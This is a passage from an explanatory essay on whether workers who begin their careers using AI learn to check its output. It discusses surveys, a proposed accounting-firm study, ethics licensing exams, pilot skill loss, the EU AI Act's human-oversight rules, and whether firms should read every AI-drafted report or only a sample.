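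People who receive careless AI work have reason to enforce review norms. In a survey cited by Microsoft researchers, 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", AI output that looks finished but isn't much use, and they estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. When an annoyed colleague complains to a junior about a careless report, it has much the same effect as a reviewer sending the work back.

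But senders have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because other studies the researchers cite found that people who admit it are trusted less and seen as less competent. The colleague may then blame the junior's ability and never mention checking. The findings also come from a single company that sells AI.

### Whether the young trust AI more

Two surveys don't suggest that starting a career with AI makes people gullible. In the Omni Calculator survey, Gen Z was the more distrustful generation, and in the Charter survey, non-managers trusted AI over their own judgement less often than managers did.

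Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 people, chosen to match the American population, how much they trusted AI's results and how often they thought it made mistakes. Demographics accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the answers, so the researchers dropped them from the analysis. How useful or exciting people found AI mattered far more.

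This looks like strong evidence against a generational divide, but a small share of the variation can hide a large gap if one of the groups is small. Suppose that a share p of the sample belongs to the AI-native cohort, and that its members differ from everyone else by d standard deviations. Membership then explains

share of variation = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

If p is one half, a share of 4% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 standard deviations. If p is a tenth, the gap is 0.68, nearly as large as the 0.74 on Shen and Tamkin's quiz. When the survey took place in May 2025, people who had started their first job in 2023 or later probably made up less than a tenth of American adults. These conversions are rough because the survey used a different kind of statistical model. Its result makes a wide gap between younger and older Americans unlikely, but it provides little evidence about recent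 recruits.

### Saying one checks, and being able to judge

Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to Kelley and colleagues' question about checking, 75% said they checked AI's results at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always". About one in nine checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which catches only errors they can recognise. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the software.

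Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked more directly at what beginners do. They collected journals in which 145 first-year software students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI over ten weeks of coursework. The students rated each answer as perfect or as having minor or major flaws, and said how sure they were.

The students rated 82% of the answers perfect and only five of the 962 seriously wrong. Nobody independently assessed the answers, so the students may have been right. But the form gave them a reason to be generous, because they had to describe what they had done about any answer they rated less than perfect. They reported 172 interventions, exactly the number of answers they had rated as flawed. They may have corrected other answers without reporting it.

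In 74% of the interventions, the student objected that the answer didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general or ignored the limits of the project. Only 17% involved something incorrect. In the 149 cases where the researchers could tell what the student did next, the student changed the answer by hand about half the time and rejected it 11 times.

Shakiba and Chaffey argue that judging whether work suits its purpose is part of oversight, and they have a point. An audit manager who rejects a correct test of the wrong invoices is doing her job. But a first-year student knows her own project better than she knows software engineering, so she can spot a poor fit more easily than an error. When the students saw minor flaws, their confidence in their own assessment also fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. That could be healthy doubt, or discomfort at noticing one problem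 without knowing how many others there are.

Chinese students reported a similar weakness. Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 313 students and interviewed 18 for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*. The students thought it was harder to get better at evaluating AI's output than at other skills, and they reported gains on assignments more often than in examinations. These findings are self-reported and were not checked with a test.

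Most of this evidence concerns willingness to review. Beginners say that they check, often have sensible rules for checking, and work with people who expect it. There is less evidence about the ability to review, and the clearest comes from experienced programmers studied on a single occasion. None of the surveys here tested whether respondents would catch a planted error.

### A study that could settle it

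The argument is about managers, but very few members of the AI-native cohort manage anyone yet. Someone who started work in January 2023 has been working for less than four years. Studies of students and interns can show what they might bring to a first managerial job, but not whether they would send a subordinate's work back.

*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of how people practise demanding skills, found that later cohorts practise in a different style, one consistent with help from AI. Neither ability nor changes in how established users practise explained the difference. The study states explicitly that its tests don't show that AI caused it.

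A better study would compare similar recruits whose first employers adopted AI at different dates. Accounting firms would suit this study because they hire every year and give beginners similar work. Suppose some firms introduced AI into junior work in January 2024 and others won't until January 2028. In 2027, researchers give files with planted errors to people hired in 2021 and 2024 at both kinds of firm. Those hired in 2021 had three years of practice before the early firms introduced AI. The figures below are invented.

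| Share of planted errors caught | Hired in 2021 | Hired in 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI in 2024 | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Firms still without AI | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

The 3-point gap at the firms without AI is the effect of three more years of experience. The gap at the early adopters is 9 points wider, which is the additional loss from having AI from the first day instead of from the fourth year. If AI lowered everyone's scores equally, the gap at the early adopters would also be 3 points, so the comparison also tests whether early career is a sensitive period.

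The researchers would run the test in two ways to find out what the recruits lack. In one, they would tell the recruits that the files contain errors and give them plenty of time, which measures skill. In the other, they would slip similar errors into a normal week's work, which also measures whether the recruits look for errors unprompted. They would remove these errors before anything reaches a client.

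The study would need a lot of people. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference needs about

n = 4 × (2.8 × 20 / 9)² ≈ 155

people in each of the four groups, or 620 altogether. It would need more in practice, and from dozens of firms, because colleagues resemble one another.

Recruits who like AI may seek out firms that use it. The researchers could reduce this problem by including only people who accepted their jobs before the firm announced its AI plans. Firms that adopted AI early may also have always been more rushed. If so, the gap between their junior and senior staff would have been wider than at other firms before 2024 too, and old performance records might show this. The study has to keep tracking people who leave, or its results will describe only those who fitted in. It wouldn't measure the effect of using AI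 at university, since the 2024 recruits at both kinds of firm had done that.

A second test in 2032 would show whether the difference lasts. By then everyone would have worked with AI for at least four years, so any remaining gap would come from how people started rather than the software they use. Some of the 2024 recruits would also lead teams, and the researchers could record how often they return work and what they ask their trainees to check.

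Late adopters are hard to find. As more firms bring AI into junior work, fewer remain for comparison, and those that hold out longest will be increasingly unusual in other ways.

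## Teaching review on purpose, and whether the old habit is worth keeping

Firms that took on trainees this autumn can't wait until 2032 to find out whether people who start work with AI learn to review. If managers no longer pass on the habit of reviewing by example, employers and regulators could teach it formally to people entering a profession, have them do some work without AI, or adopt a rule that requires checking.

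### An examination with more ethics in it

The best evidence that studying for an examination can matter, even compared with years of watching colleagues, comes from the licensing examination for American investment advisers. A new version in 2010 had less on rules and ethics and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change to test whether the examination's content affected how advisers later behaved.

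The study compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and the same year. For example, two advisers at one Denver branch in 2014 might have passed the exam in 2009 and 2011. They would have the same managers and similar clients, so the branch's culture couldn't explain a difference between them. Advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If 8 in every 1,000 of the other advisers committed misconduct over some period (an invented figure), the rate for this group would be 6 in 1,000.

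Kowaleski and colleagues think the examination changed what advisers regarded as acceptable. Based on their evidence, neither knowledge of particular rules nor a change in who enters the job fully explains the result. Sutherland suggests in an MIT Sloan press release that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

According to MIT Sloan, the least experienced advisers responded most to the examination, and experienced ones responded less. Because both groups studied for the same one, this bears directly on whether early career is a sensitive period. But the experienced advisers may have had less to learn because they had already learned the rules elsewhere. Different cohorts also took the older and newer versions of the examination, and someone who qualified in 2009 started out in a financial crisis.

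Advisers with a history of misconduct, or who worked at firms where it was common, often showed no effect. In Harrison and Carroll's terms, the pull of colleagues was too strong. An accounting firm where managers sign files without reading them is therefore unlikely to become careful by hiring people with a good certificate.

A firm may not keep those people either. Advisers who had passed the version of the examination with more ethics were more likely to leave an employer that had a scandal, and their departures predicted further scandals. Some worked at Wells Fargo, the American bank where staff had opened accounts customers had not asked for. That scandal became public in 2016 and the examination had changed in 2010, so these advisers must have taken it at least six years earlier. The lesson seems to have lasted, although more experienced advisers may also have found it easier to get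 another job.

Avoiding misconduct is different from catching other people's errors, so an examination meant to teach review would probably have to include a file with something wrong in it and test whether candidates send it back.

### Practising without the software

Trainee auditors used to learn what an ordinary invoice looks like by checking a few hundred of them, and one faulty file in an examination can't replace that. Protected practice is work that an employer deliberately keeps free of AI, so that people learn to do it and can judge it later. No firm, audit regulator or medical body seems to have published measurements of how well protected practice works in the context of generative AI, so the case for it rests on evidence from related areas.

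Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Autopilots do most of the flying on a modern airliner, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In 2014, Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

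With only 16 pilots the result is tentative, but it suggests that an employer should choose carefully which skills to protect. Having trainees type a report themselves once a month may preserve the skill they were least likely to lose. They seem more likely to lose the ability to decide which invoices to test, or to notice that a total can't be right.

Switching the software off now and then probably isn't enough, since the Polish endoscopists found fewer growths on the days they worked without it. But they were experienced and doing their normal work, without the correction a trainee gets when her manager goes through her unaided work.

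Protected practice costs money. If software lets a trainee finish two files a day instead of one, working without it one day a week yields nine files instead of ten. The employer bears that loss, and the trainee may take what she has learned to a competitor. A firm under fee pressure therefore has good reason to let others do the training, which is an argument for a professional body to require it of every firm.

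Cheaper versions keep the software but change when people see its answer. A trainee could write down what she thinks is wrong with a file before opening the AI's comments, so that she has her own judgement to compare with them. An employer could also plant errors for reviewers to find, much as airport security adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns straight away whether she spotted it, whereas ordinary reviewing rarely gives such quick feedback.

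### What European law asks of an overseer

Rules already require people to check work in some fields, such as auditing. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, extends such requirements to certain uses of AI. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as lifts. They would not normally cover the use of AI to draft an audit paper or sales report.

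Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in its consolidated text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
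- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, much like the two signatures on a payment. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

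The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

Competence and authority closely match the skill and the power to reject outputs that a review habit requires. The articles address disposition only as awareness of automation bias, and a recruiter can be aware of that bias and still accept every ranking the software gives her. Outside biometric identification, neither article requires a person to examine each output before it takes effect. So a company could comply with both and still not have an oversight norm in the sense used here.

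#### Later dates and a softer duty to train

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

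The delay matters because a system already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that buys applicant-ranking software in 2027 might therefore use it for years without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

The amendments also weakened the duty that applies to ordinary office work. Providers and deployers of any AI system used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. An online course would probably be enough, even if the people who took it could not spot an invented figure.

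Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much of the burden on providers. A provider can display a warning about automation bias, but the deployer decides whether a recruiter looks at forty or four hundred applications a day. They also expect trouble with enforcement. It's hard to see how an inspector would prove that someone was unaware of her own bias.

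### Whether people can do what the law asks

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, has a more basic objection. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies rely on an ability most people don't have. The research he reviews suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that training doesn't remove automation bias.

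Green draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about automated industrial plants in 1983. She pointed out that automation deprives operators of practice, yet they are still expected to step in when something unusual happens. She also called monitoring impossible in some cases. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check each one as it happens.

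Green argues that oversight rules can do harm as well as fail. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because a caseworker will have the final say, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the oversight they propose, and then to obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

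One reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee a machine depends a good deal on experience and workload, which an employer can change. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists coped far better with wrong suggestions than the least experienced. Reviewers at the software company wrote as many careful comments as before but ran out of hours. Green accepts that some improvement is possible. Article 26 at least asks deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, authority and support, instead of just putting a person at the end of the process.

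This is a fair answer to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it does little to answer the claim that nobody has checked whether they do. A company can appoint a qualified overseer with full authority and never learn that she misses most errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that inspectors can use a checklist, which takes little effort but may show nothing about whether oversight works, or measure the effect of oversight, which takes time and must be repeated for each setting.

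Measurement can be simple, though. Suppose an inspector plants 29 errors in an overseer's normal work and she catches them all. Someone who misses one error in ten would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so the inspector can be fairly confident that she misses fewer than that. The result holds only for the kinds of error the inspector thought of, and an overseer who knows about the test will look harder than usual. Even so, it would meet a large part of Green's demand for evidence, which a signed checklist wouldn't do.

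### Whether anyone should still read everything

All of this assumes that the habit is worth passing on. Many people who work with AI would say that a manager who reads every output is keeping up a practice from a time when staff produced much less. They would have firms read a sample, run automated tests on the rest and let AI programs do the first review.

The strongest evidence for those who would drop the habit of reading everything comes from the software company, where people reviewed a much smaller share of changes than before, yet the share that developers had to undo stayed roughly the same. Sampling is also normal practice in auditing, where a trainee may test forty invoices out of several thousand. Green's evidence can also be used to support their case, because if people catch few errors by reading, a firm loses little when they stop. Insisting on reading everything would then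 be the kind of baggage that Dokko and colleagues found among experienced insurance adjusters.

Checking a random sample of AI output is a good way to learn that a process makes errors, but a poor way to catch all of them. Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 AI-drafted reports a month, of which 20 contain a serious error, and a manager reads 150 chosen at random. If she spots every error she meets, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad report, but on average she will stop only 3 of the 20 from reaching a client. That may be acceptable for sales summaries that the firm can correct the next week, but it isn't much use for a £40,000 payment that the bank can't recall.

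AI reviewers could cover the other 850 reports. If a program catches 80% of errors, it leaves 4 of the 20. A second program with the same success rate would leave fewer than one if its misses were independent of the first's. If both miss the same errors, 4 remain. Programs trained on similar text may well miss the same errors. That is probably the best reason to have a person check some of the work, since people also miss many errors, but often different ones.

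The case for keeping skilled human readers is that somebody has to know whether the sample, the tests and the AI reviewers are any good. The error rate that a firm records is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors its readers recognise:

recorded rate = e · s

where e is the share of reports with an error and s is the share of those errors that readers notice. With invented figures for a firm whose readers slowly lose their skill, the records might look like this.

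| | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a serious error (e) | 1% | 2% |
| Errors that readers notice (s) | 80% | 40% |
| Error rate in the firm's records | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The records haven't changed even though the errors have doubled. The software company's steady figures may also miss a rise in errors, because developers undo only the changes that somebody has recognised as bad.

The radiologists provide the best evidence that s depends on practice, although people who stay in a specialty for decades may also have been better at it from the start. Evidence that s will fall over a career spent with AI is thinner, because studies of such a loss cover only months or a few years. A firm could test its own readers by planting errors in its samples and counting how many they find.

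Both camps would keep people who can judge the work. They disagree about how many a firm needs, and about whether reading 150 reports a month will keep someone as good at judging as reading 1,000 did. Nobody has measured how much reading is enough. If a few dozen reports were enough, there would be little reason to defend the old habit except where a single error does lasting damage.

Sampling also gives trainees less feedback, which the error rate doesn't measure. Suppose a trainee hands in ten reports a week, and her manager reads them all and returns one in five. She gets two back every week. If the manager reads only 15% of them, she gets one back about every three weeks, and she could easily conclude that nobody cares what she sends. A firm could avoid this by reading everything from people in their first two years and sampling everyone else's work.
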